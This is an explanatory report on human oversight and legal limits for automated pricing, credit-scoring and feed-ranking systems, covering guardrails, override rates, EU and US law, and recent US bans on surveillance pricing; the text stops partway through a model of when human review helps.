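# Human oversight and policy limits on AI decisions in pricing, credit scoring and content feeds

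## How automated prices, loan decisions and feeds are made, and where people set limits

A decision system consists of software that sets a price, scores or decides a credit application, or orders the posts in a social media feed, together with the rules and people around it. An online shop may use one to reprice its whole range overnight, and a bank may use one to answer a loan application in seconds. The definition includes people because managers choose what the software should maximise and staff specify the results it must never produce.

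A policy guardrail is a limit that people set in advance and the system must obey, such as a maximum price change or a rule to refuse every applicant under 18. In human review, a person examines a single decision, either before it takes effect or after a complaint. The reviewer may override the system, which means replacing its output with a different decision. Human oversight is the broadest term and covers every way that people watch, limit, correct or stop a decision system.

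### From demand forecast to price tag

Pricing software usually begins by forecasting how many units of a product would sell at each of several prices. A program called an optimiser then searches for the price that best meets a stated objective. *Elasticity Based Demand Forecasting and Price Optimization for Online Retail* (2021) describes a simple version. The software forecasts demand and revenue at prices between the lowest and highest the retailer has charged, and the optimiser picks one price for each of the next eight weeks.

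The best price depends on the shop's objective, which a sales forecast cannot determine. If a shop expects to sell 100 lamps at €40 or 70 at €50, revenue is higher at €40 (€4,000 against €3,500). But if each lamp costs the shop €25, profit is higher at €50 (€1,750 against €1,500). A shop that needs to empty its warehouse might charge less than €40.

The system then applies the firm's guardrails to the optimiser's price. If L is the lowest price the firm allows, U the highest and p the optimiser's price, a simple rule sets the final price at min(U, max(L, p)). This keeps p if it falls within the range and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Tao Factory, a marketplace on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. Each day it uses a language model to propose changes to the discounts on about 200,000 products. Each discount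 must stay within fixed bounds and can change only by a limited amount per day. The system moves any proposal outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

A pricing algorithm can respond to an out-of-range price in other ways, and the choice of response can be part of the seller's pricing strategy as well as a safeguard. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) recreates, for an experiment, the repricing tools that sellers use on online marketplaces. Prices there run from 2 to 10, and when a computed price crosses either bound, the seller's algorithm can go to the maximum, go to the minimum or keep the current price. A rule that always undercuts a rival by one unit may eventually hit the floor. Under the "minimum" setting the price stays there, while under the "maximum" setting it jumps back to 10.

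Some firms set limits before the program searches for an answer, instead of checking the answer afterwards. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a program for planning promotion calendars. Users enter margin requirements, spending limits and restrictions on retail prices, and the program looks for the best calendar that satisfies them.

A manager makes the final decision and may accept the price or change it. At the fashion retailer Zalando, managers can choose among several sets of discounts that the software has prepared (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026, *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*).

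All of these examples concern dynamic pricing, in which a price changes over time with demand, stock or competitors' prices, for all customers alike. Typically, an umbrella costs everyone more on a rainy day. Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge different customers different prices for the same thing. For example, the umbrella costs more for a customer whose purchase history suggests that she never compares shops. People confuse the two because the same forecasting methods can be used for both. Ma and colleagues keep individual user profiles out of their system to rule out price discrimination, so its pricing is dynamic, although that alone does not make its prices low or fair.

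### From loan application to appeal

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how German banks decide consumer loans of up to about one million euros, drawing on a roundtable and on interviews with 19 experts. The bank combines its own records of income, spending and account history with an outside score, usually from the credit agency Schufa. Its software turns these data into a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software makes no clear recommendation, and the application goes to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. Managers told the researchers that the lights follow fairly simple rules set by management, without machine learning, yet some employees who worked closely with the system called it AI.

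The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains how the scoring behind such lights works in its manual for examiners of credit card lenders. The text dates from March 2007, but it describes the same parts that Züger and colleagues found. A credit score mainly ranks applicants from riskier to safer, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024). To learn how often borrowers with a given score default, the lender has to compare the score with the record of its own loans. For the same score, an industry chart may show 1 bad account in 20 while the bank itself sees 5 in 20.

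The lender then picks a cutoff score, below which it refuses credit. Lowering the cutoff brings in more customers but also more losses, while raising it means refusing more applicants who would have repaid. These mistaken refusals are harder to detect than bad loans, which appear in the lender's accounts, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Lenders may apply other rules alongside the cutoff. A bankruptcy on file may count against the applicant separately from the score. Many lenders also have a referral band, a range of scores or uncertainty within which a case goes to a person instead of being decided automatically; the yellow light is one example. The FDIC describes another way to create such a band, using two scores with a cutoff for each. Applicants who pass both get credit, those who fail both do not, and those who pass only one fall into a gray area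 that the lender can study more closely.

That referral goes to an underwriter, an employee who judges whether the bank should lend. Approving someone below the cutoff is a low-side override, and refusing someone above it is a high-side override. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) also groups overrides by reason: new information that the score left out, a special policy for certain applications, or the underwriter's judgment alone. Banks track how often each type happens. If 1,000 applicants score below the cutoff and underwriters approve 30 of them, the low-side override rate is 3%. In the FDIC's view, too many overrides amount to having no cutoff and make it hard to tell whether the score works.

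A US lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice, a statement of the specific reasons. The notice makes an appeal practical. If the reason given is a missed payment, an applicant who never missed one knows which record to dispute before asking the lender to reconsider.

### From candidate posts to a feed

A feed involves far more decisions, each of them tiny. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how software gathers signals about the available posts, such as who wrote them and how the user has interacted with that person before, and how a lightweight model narrows the posts to about 500. Further models predict which of these the user will find relevant and valuable. The system uses the predictions to score each post, then sorts the posts by score.

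X describes a similar process for its "For You" feed, whose code it published in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from the wider network. A model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. In its simplest form, the score is w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …, where each P is a predicted probability and each w is its weight. Raising the weight on replies would rank posts higher when people seem likely to answer them. People can therefore steer the whole feed by changing the weights, without looking at a single post.

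Filters remove some candidates altogether. Demotion, a milder measure, shows an item to fewer people or lower in the feed. To demote posts, Meta predicts whether a post is problematic and combines that with its other predictions about the post to produce the final order.

Nobody can review such rankings one at a time. Facebook (2021) reported ranking more than 1,000 posts per user per day for over two billion people, which comes to more than two trillion scores daily. Moderators instead review particular posts, often after users report them. Users also have some control over ranking. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, clicking "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily changes the ranking score of a post and others like it. Authors can appeal a removal if the platform allows it. Demotion is harder to contest because an author whose post reaches fewer readers may not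 know why.

### What each kind of limit can stop

A banned input is information kept out of the system, as when a lender excludes ethnicity or a shop excludes customer profiles. The ban prevents only direct use of that information. A lender that excludes ethnicity but keeps postcodes may still refuse one ethnic group more often, because a postcode can indicate ethnicity. This is called disparate impact, which means a worse outcome for a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. Detecting it requires comparing outcomes across groups, and a lender that never collects the banned data may struggle to do so.

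Limits on outputs work best against large errors. A price floor stops a retailer from selling a €400 television for €4 because of a misplaced decimal point, but it does not catch a television priced at €400 that should cost €340.

Limits on the speed of change give people time to notice that something has gone wrong, but small steps add up. A price that rises by 5% a day stays within a 5% daily cap, yet more than doubles in 15 days. This is a reason to combine a daily cap with fixed outer bounds, as Ma and colleagues do. A daily cap also slows down justified changes as well as mistaken ones.

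Referral rules send a case to a person only when the system rates it as doubtful, so a mistake the system makes with high confidence gets no human review. One adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the bank's system showed no income, so the automatic answer would always have been no. Such cases were rescued by soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into data, such as a borrower's explanation of a gap in income. This information helps only if an employee hears it and has permission to act on it.

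A stop switch lets staff halt the system, but its usefulness depends on how well monitoring detects problems. It also needs a fallback. A shop can return to yesterday's prices and a feed can show posts in chronological order, but a lender that switches off its scoring has to assign staff to review applications.

### When people look, and how they go wrong

Only review before a decision takes effect can prevent a mistake from reaching the customer, but it is slow and covers only the cases sent to a reviewer. Review after a complaint costs less, but it relies on customers to spot the error. A refused applicant may go to another bank without complaining, and shoppers who pay a personalised price seldom know what others paid.

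Some faults appear only when people review the system as a whole. For example, audits and back-tests, which compare past forecasts with what happened, can show that default rates no longer rise as scores fall. This discovery usually comes too late to help the individual customer. In the German case, internal auditors, outside auditors, the financial supervisor BaFin and the European Central Bank all carry out audits.

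Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use three labels that often appear in policy writing. A "human in the loop" takes part in decisions, a "human on the loop" monitors software that otherwise runs by itself, and a "human in command" keeps final authority over the system. They also relay a warning that adding a person can simply give the firm someone to blame for failures the person had no real means to prevent.

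Even a reviewer with real power over a decision can rely on the system too much or too little. Automation bias is following a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the output even where following it would give better results, as when a commuter stops using a route planner after one bad morning, although its routes are still better than her own guesses. In Züger and colleagues' interviews, a bank employee came close to algorithm aversion by turning against a business customer because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. The discretion that helped the man with the severance payment also allowed the employee to act on this hunch.

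For this reason, an override rate is hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 1% could mean that the system is good and the underwriters are attentive, or that the underwriters have stopped reading the files. The only way to tell which is to check the outcomes of the cases, including those where nobody changed the decision.

### Three aims, and the evidence on each

Oversight may serve the firm's profit, the accuracy of its decisions, or the fair treatment of the customer. A lender that stops refusing people who would have repaid serves all three aims. But the aims can conflict, as when a shop predicts more accurately what each customer is willing to pay and raises its profit by charging some of them more. Züger and colleagues define a good credit decision as one that is at least profitable, low in defaults and lawful. They add non-discrimination as a separate standard, which suggests that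 it does not follow from the others.

A study that measures one aim therefore provides little evidence about the others. When Ma and colleagues tested their system on randomly assigned products, the total value of goods sold over 14 days rose by 13.21% relative to an earlier pricing model, and the return on investment rose by 7.59%. These results are good for the marketplace, but they don't show whether buyers got a fair deal. They also don't show how much the limits contributed, because the test compared whole pricing systems.

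Different kinds of evidence can establish different things. Legal texts show what firms owe their customers, but not whether firms comply. Researchers can use models and simulations to work out when review should help, given assumptions about what reviewers know and how often they err. Controlled experiments show how people respond to an algorithm's advice when little else varies, but the participants may have no experience of lending or pricing and little at stake. Field experiments inside firms involve real staff and real money, but the firm tends to measure what it cares about. Records of deployed systems cover many more decisions but usually lack a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is a particular problem for refused loans. Outside investigators can uncover practices that a company would not publish, but cases found because they looked suspicious are a poor guide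 to how common a practice is.

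## What the law requires of firms

As of December 2026, a bank in the European Union that uses software to help reject a consumer loan application must give the applicant a human review. A US bank must give specific reasons for a refusal, but federal law does not require it to reconsider. A supermarket in Maryland does not have to give customers reasons for its prices or a human review, but it may not use their personal data to charge them more for food. Credit law mostly covers what happens after a refusal, while the new pricing laws restrict which data firms may use to set prices. The EU's rules on content feeds focus on authors whose posts have lost reach.

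### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

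Lenders still have considerable room to automate decisions. A firm may do so if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

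The word "solely" lets firms argue that the rule does not cover them. A lender can have an employee approve each refusal based on a credit score, and then argue that a human made the decision. A credit agency can argue that it only supplies the score and does not make the decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected the agency's version of this argument in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant in Germany after receiving her score from Schufa, the agency that supplies the scores behind the banks' traffic lights described above. She asked Schufa what data it held and how it had calculated the score. Schufa outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise,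 the court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation, because only the agency could provide it but only the bank would have a duty to do so.

Scoring can still be lawful, but the agency needs one of Article 22's three grounds and must provide the safeguards that go with it. The court left it to German judges to decide whether a national provision on scoring was a valid ground.

The test is easy to apply at the extremes. If a red light depends almost entirely on Schufa's score and staff nearly always follow it, the score is the decision, even though an employee sends the letter. A yellow light leaves the decision to a risk analyst, so the score is not the decision. The judgment gives little guidance on cases in between. The German court that referred the dispute had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the EU court did not need to rule on banks that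 follow the score, for example, 70% of the time.

A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, covers what the firm must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a weak result in an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the firm must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough.

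The court suggested that a firm might show how much the result would have changed with different data. A lender could tell an applicant, for example, that she would have passed with one missed payment in the past year instead of three. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the applicant's interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. National law may not replace this case-by-case decision with a blanket exclusion for trade secrets.

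The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, let firms make significant decisions automatically on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but keep tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Customers must still be able to learn about the decision, give their views on it, have a person intervene and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated, and so covered by these rules, if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

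### A borrower's right to a reviewer

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further than the GDPR for most consumer loans of up to €100,000, excluding mortgages. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Because a directive works through national legislation, a borrower's exact rights depend on her country's law.

Article 18 requires the lender to assess whether the applicant can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The lender may not use sensitive data or data from social networks. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant may request and obtain human intervention from the lender. She is also entitled to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She may give her own view and ask the lender to review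 the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

Under the GDPR, a bank can argue that its employee played a large enough part in a decision to take the case outside Article 22. That argument hardly matters under the directive, because the word "involves" means the right exists even if software did only some of the work. An applicant who got a yellow light and was then refused by the risk analyst can also ask for a review.

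The right would have let the man with the severance payment in Züger and colleagues' interviews explain why his record showed no income. A sympathetic reviewer still could not ignore the risk, because the directive allows the lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys its scoring software is normally a deployer, while one that builds its own is both.

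Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. In lending, the right most obviously at stake is protection from discrimination.

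Under the third paragraph, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it works. The provider can build a measure into the product, such as a screen that shows which facts lowered a score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second look at refusals close to the cutoff.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

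- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies (an underwriter might need to know that few self-employed borrowers were in the training data);
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing that a score of 600 is a place in a ranking and not a probability of default;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
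- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 applies only to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for credit scoring, and it does not require a person to examine every loan application or any fixed share of them. The provider must make oversight possible, but how much takes place depends largely on the lender.

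Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as lenders, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 86 entitles a person seriously affected by a high-risk system to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

These duties do not yet apply to lenders. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Some lending systems may also fall outside the AI Act. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, and managers at German banks described their traffic lights in roughly those terms. A system outside the Act could still make automated decisions under the GDPR. The outside score that feeds the lights might need separate treatment, because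 an agency may have produced it with a statistical model.

### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

US federal credit law has no general right to human intervention. Its main protection is the adverse action notice, which lenders owe under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender usually has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The regulation has no exception for models too complicated for the lender to explain.

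The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the refusal relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used, with the main factors behind it. It must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. If she disputes something, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. This helps someone whose file contains another person's debt, but it does much less for the man with the severance payment, because his record was accurate and the bank drew the wrong conclusion from it.

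Disparate impact is the most contested part of Regulation B. The regulation's official commentary long recognised that a neutral rule could break the law through its effects, even if the lender intended no discrimination. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed removing this test, arguing that the statute does not authorise it. Under the test, a lender whose postcode rule shuts out one ethnic group may have to justify the rule and consider a less harmful alternative. If the test is removed, a claim under Regulation B requires evidence that the lender treated people differently, for example by choosing postcode as a deliberate stand-in for ethnicity. A US lender therefore first needs to establish whether the change has taken legal effect before it decides how to test its software. State law may impose its own test either way.

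Bank supervisors also oversee lenders' use of this software. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to find a model's faults and influential enough to get them fixed. They also asked banks to check whether a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. This oversight covers the whole system and mainly protects the bank. An applicant cannot rely on such guidance to demand a review of her case.

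Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, covered software that plays a substantial part in important decisions, including lending. Consumers who received an unfavourable decision were to get the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and efforts to rewrite the law continued. The 2024 text therefore shows the state's original intent more reliably than lenders' current duties to their customers.

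### Bans on personalised prices

The first laws on automated pricing required disclosure. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when an automated decision has personalised the price. New York State has required a similar notice since November 2025. The notice reads "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", wording that the New York State Assembly's *A. 9349--B* (2025) would delete from the law. The attorney general must first send an offending business a cease-and-desist letter, and a court may then fine it up to $1,000 per violation. Shoppers can learn from such a notice that their price is personalised, but not whether it is higher than other people's.

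In 2026 several US states and cities, starting with Maryland, moved from requiring disclosure of surveillance pricing to banning it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), the original bill would have covered all merchants and required retailers to keep prices constant through each business day. Legislators removed both provisions. The final law applies to grocers with at least 15,000 square feet of space and to services that deliver groceries.

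The Maryland act bans "dynamic pricing", which it confusingly defines as setting a personalised price from a consumer's personal data. Ordinary price changes that apply to everyone remain lawful. The ban covers only higher prices for food that is exempt from the state's sales tax. A separate provision forbids using data on protected characteristics, such as race or sex, to deny a customer an advantage that others receive. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists nine exemptions, including loyalty programmes that anyone may join, subscriptions, differences in local supply or demand, and prices offered to customers who agree to provide personal data in exchange.

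Connecticut passed broader restrictions in two bills, SB 4 and HB 5563. From 1 July 2027, retailers of all kinds and third-party delivery services may not use personal data to set customised prices, according to ICSC's *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm* reports that other businesses may continue the practice but must disclose it. The law has exemptions for discounts, and consumers must rely on the attorney general to enforce it. EPIC, a privacy group, rates both the scope and the enforcement provisions above Maryland's in *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026).

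New Jersey and Seattle also have bans, according to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. New Jersey's covers groceries and, unlike the Maryland and Connecticut laws, lets shoppers themselves sue.

The two New York bills are the most detailed. The city council passed its ban on surveillance pricing, Int. 891-A, by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November 2026, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed it as awaiting the mayor's signature in early December. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the bill, which becomes law after 30 days unless he vetoes it, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The state legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, in early June. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to act on it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just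 Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). She had not done so by 24 November, when Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) compared the two bills.

Both texts ban prices that an algorithm sets, wholly or partly, by using personal data to charge customers different amounts for the same thing. Unlike Maryland's law, they ban personalised prices even when those prices are lower, except for the discounts they list as permitted.

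| | Maryland, HB 895 | New York City, Int. 891-A | New York State, A. 9349-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 October 2026 | Passed; on the mayor's desk; takes effect one year after becoming law | Passed; on the governor's desk; takes effect 180 days after becoming law |
| Who must comply | Large grocers and grocery delivery services | Any business based in the city or dealing with consumers there | Nearly all businesses based or operating in the state |
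| Banned conduct | Using personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food | Using personal data in an algorithm to charge people different prices | The same as in the city's bill |
| Main exemptions | Loyalty programmes, promotions, subscriptions, local costs and demand, consent | Disclosed discounts based on membership, purchase history or a group the customer says she belongs to; insurance; creditworthiness | Nearly the same as in the city's bill |
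| Enforcer | Attorney general | City authorities | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, $25,000 for a repeat | $1,000 per violation; each customer or transaction may count separately | $5,000 for the first violation, $20,000 for each later one, plus restitution |
| Chance to correct the fault first | 45 days | 30 days, once, for small businesses that fully repay customers | None |

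The exemption for creditworthiness leaves risk-based interest rates to credit law. A bank in New York could still charge a riskier borrower a higher interest rate based on her credit report.

Under the city's bill, a business that offers personalised discounts, including lawful ones, must let customers ask which personal data it considered in setting a price and how it used them, a requirement that resembles the one in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. Neither the two New York texts nor Maryland's law gives customers a right to have a person review the price.

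### One cereal coupon under two laws

Suppose a large supermarket sells a box of cereal for $5. Anyone can join its loyalty programme, and the software sends one member, Dana, a $1 coupon because she has bought cereal three times this month.

The coupon is lawful in Maryland because Dana's price is lower than the shelf price, and the act exempts loyalty benefits in any case. The supermarket could also use her phone's location to send the coupon as she walks past a competitor. It would only have to avoid using data on protected characteristics in a way that denied other customers the same advantage.

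Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) lists several conditions the coupon must meet in New York City. The supermarket must disclose that it uses purchase history. It must offer the discount uniformly, so every member who meets the published condition of three purchases in a month gets the same $1. It may not combine the purchase history with any other personal data except Dana's membership. If the software also uses her location, the discount is illegal, even though it lowers her price.

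The supermarket could raise the shelf price to $6 and send $1 coupons to the members its software predicts would otherwise leave. Dana would still pay $5 and her less price-conscious neighbour would pay $6, the result opponents of surveillance pricing want to prevent. Maryland's act bans a "higher" price but does not define the normal price to compare it with, so the supermarket could argue that everyone faces the same $6 and that the coupon is an exempt promotion.

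The New York State bill defines a reference price as the price that the business has openly offered to the public for a reasonably substantial and recent period, and it requires a discount to be a genuine reduction from that price. This would stop the supermarket from inventing a $6 price overnight. It wouldn't stop the supermarket from making a lasting increase to $6 and then offering a disclosed coupon to members who haven't bought cereal for two months, because the bill lets a retailer base discounts on the timing and frequency of purchases.

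### What critics and retailers object to

Consumer groups want the bans to have tighter exemptions and want more people to be able to enforce them. In Connecticut, Consumer Reports wants businesses to publish their discounts and the terms attached to them. Otherwise, it argues, a shop can secretly profile its customers and present the resulting prices as discounts. It also wants consumers to be able to sue, because the attorney general's resources are limited. Legislators removed the right to sue from the New York State bill. New York City's consumer protection department, DCWP, asked the council to include it in Int. 891, but the version that passed does not.

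Maryland's attorney general's office expected to need one additional lawyer and one technologist for enforcement, at about $325,000 a year. Analysts at the state's Department of Legislative Services were not convinced that there would be enough complaints to justify the extra staff. But few complaints could mean either that shops comply or that nobody has noticed violations.

The definitions also leave a gap for randomised pricing, because a shop can show different prices to randomly chosen customers without using personal data. When investigators found that shoppers on the grocery platform Instacart saw different prices for the same items, the company described the differences as randomised tests, IBTimes UK reported. If that description was accurate, a ban on using personal data might not cover the practice, although to customers it would look the same as pricing based on their data.

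Retailers make almost the opposite complaint, that the laws are too broad and address a problem that hardly exists. Maryland grocers protested that they already charged everyone the same. Opponents quoted in DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) warned that shops might respond with higher uniform prices, and that the law could discourage markdowns on food about to expire. The second warning is hard to reconcile with the text, because marking down yogurt for every customer requires no personal data. The trade association NetChoice (2026) made the same objection about markdowns to New York City's original bill. The state bill expressly allows inventory-based discounts that are generally available without personal data.

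*The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), by the Business Council of New York State, the state's largest business lobby, discusses each of the discounts threatened by an earlier version of the bill. The final version addresses several of the Council's objections. Firms may now make birthday offers if the customer supplied the date herself. A shop may apply a senior discount automatically if it tells the customer that she qualifies. Firms may also make offers to win back former customers if those offers rely on purchase history alone.

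One remaining objection is that a shop could not offer a shopper 10% off to buy the coat she left in her online basket, according to a memo from the state attorney general's office described in WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). Under the memo's reading, shops could offer "just for you" coupons based on what a family often buys. Grocers are less confident that they could, because the bill requires shops to offer discounts "uniformly" to eligible customers. The head of their state association told WXXI News that members would stop offering loyalty programmes.

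That sounds exaggerated, given how much the text permits, but the uncertainty is real because the bill does not specify how narrow a condition can be. A condition such as "members who bought this brand of coffee on four Tuesdays in May" may be uniform on paper but fit only one person.

The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) objected to overlapping rules, arguing that businesses facing both a city and a state ban would drop their data-based discounts altogether. The final city and state texts are similar, which weakens this argument, but their enforcers and penalties still differ.

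Courts may narrow the bans. A federal court in New York has blocked the state's ban on setting rents by algorithm, treating pricing recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz considers three parts of the city's bill vulnerable under the same reasoning: the liability of firms that supply pricing recommendations, the limits on processing data, and the ban on advertising personalised offers. The White House has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome. In May 2026, the law firm DLA Piper saw no comprehensive federal AI statute coming soon.

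### Feeds: reasons, complaints and a choice of ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closer to credit law. Article 17 requires a platform to send the author a statement of reasons when it removes a post, demotes it in the feed or otherwise restricts it because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must give the facts and the legal or contractual ground, explain how to challenge the decision, and disclose whether automated means played a part.

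The duty does not cover ordinary ranking. If a post about stamp collecting appears low in a feed because the model predicts little interest, the platform does not owe its author a statement. The boundary is less clear when a platform combines predicted interest with considerations that do trigger the duty in one calculation, as Meta does. The Act does not specify how large the effect on a post's position must be before the platform owes the author a statement.

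Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to a platform about a restriction, free of charge. The platform may use software to handle complaints but may not decide them by automated means alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This rule covers only complaints, so the first decision to restrict a post can be fully automatic. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, although its decision does not bind the platform. Small platforms are generally exempt from both articles.

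Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommendation systems and why some count more than others. A platform could comply by saying that it gives replies more importance than likes, without publishing the numerical weights. A platform that offers several ways of ordering the feed must also let users switch between them easily.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. That version need not be the default. In October 2025, a first-instance court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice of such a feed instead of returning her to the profiled one when she reopened the app.

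### How good a review has to be

All the European texts require human involvement at some point, but none sets a standard for the quality of that person's work. The GDPR guarantees "human intervention" without defining it. European data protection authorities tried to clarify the term in 2018 guidelines, under which the involvement must be more than a token gesture and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. UK law refers to "meaningful" involvement, which is also unclear, and leaves ministers to decide part of what counts. The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to a review but doesn't specify how long it should take or whether the employee who refused the credit may conduct it.

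The AI Act is the most explicit about the reviewer's abilities. Reviewers need competence, training, authority and an awareness of automation bias. But the Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum error rate, and it does not require anyone to test whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Legislators could write a concrete procedure when they wanted one, as they did for biometric identification, where two people must check separately. Even that rule does not say how accurate the two people have to be.

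There are reasons for the law not to set a minimum review time or reversal rate. A minimum of ten minutes per case would be too long for correcting a mistyped income and too short for assessing a business owner with irregular earnings. A required rate of reversals would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by overturning sound decisions. But without any measure of quality, a supervisor can check the procedure much more easily than the result.

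An override rate does not show by itself how well a bank reviews its software's decisions. For example, two banks might each review 1,000 refusals. At the first, employees reread the data that the software used and uphold every decision. At the second, they telephone the applicants, learn about severance payments and misfiled debts, and reverse 60. The first bank may have complied as fully as the second if its employees had the training and authority to decide otherwise and considered whatever the applicants told them.

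## What models and simulations say about when review and limits help

A bank can follow every rule on human review and still have reviewers who make its decisions worse. Whether review helps depends on how often the software errs, how many of its mistakes the reviewers catch and how many sound decisions they overturn. Simple arithmetic can show what those figures would have to be for review to help, but the actual figures have to come from data.

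### When a reviewer removes more errors than she adds

Suppose a system decides N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer examines every case. She corrects a share d of the wrong decisions but also spoils a share f of the right ones, for example by refusing a borrower whom the software had correctly approved. She removes Ned errors and adds N(1 − e)f new ones, so the number of errors falls by

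N[ed − (1 − e)f].

If the result is negative, the review does harm.

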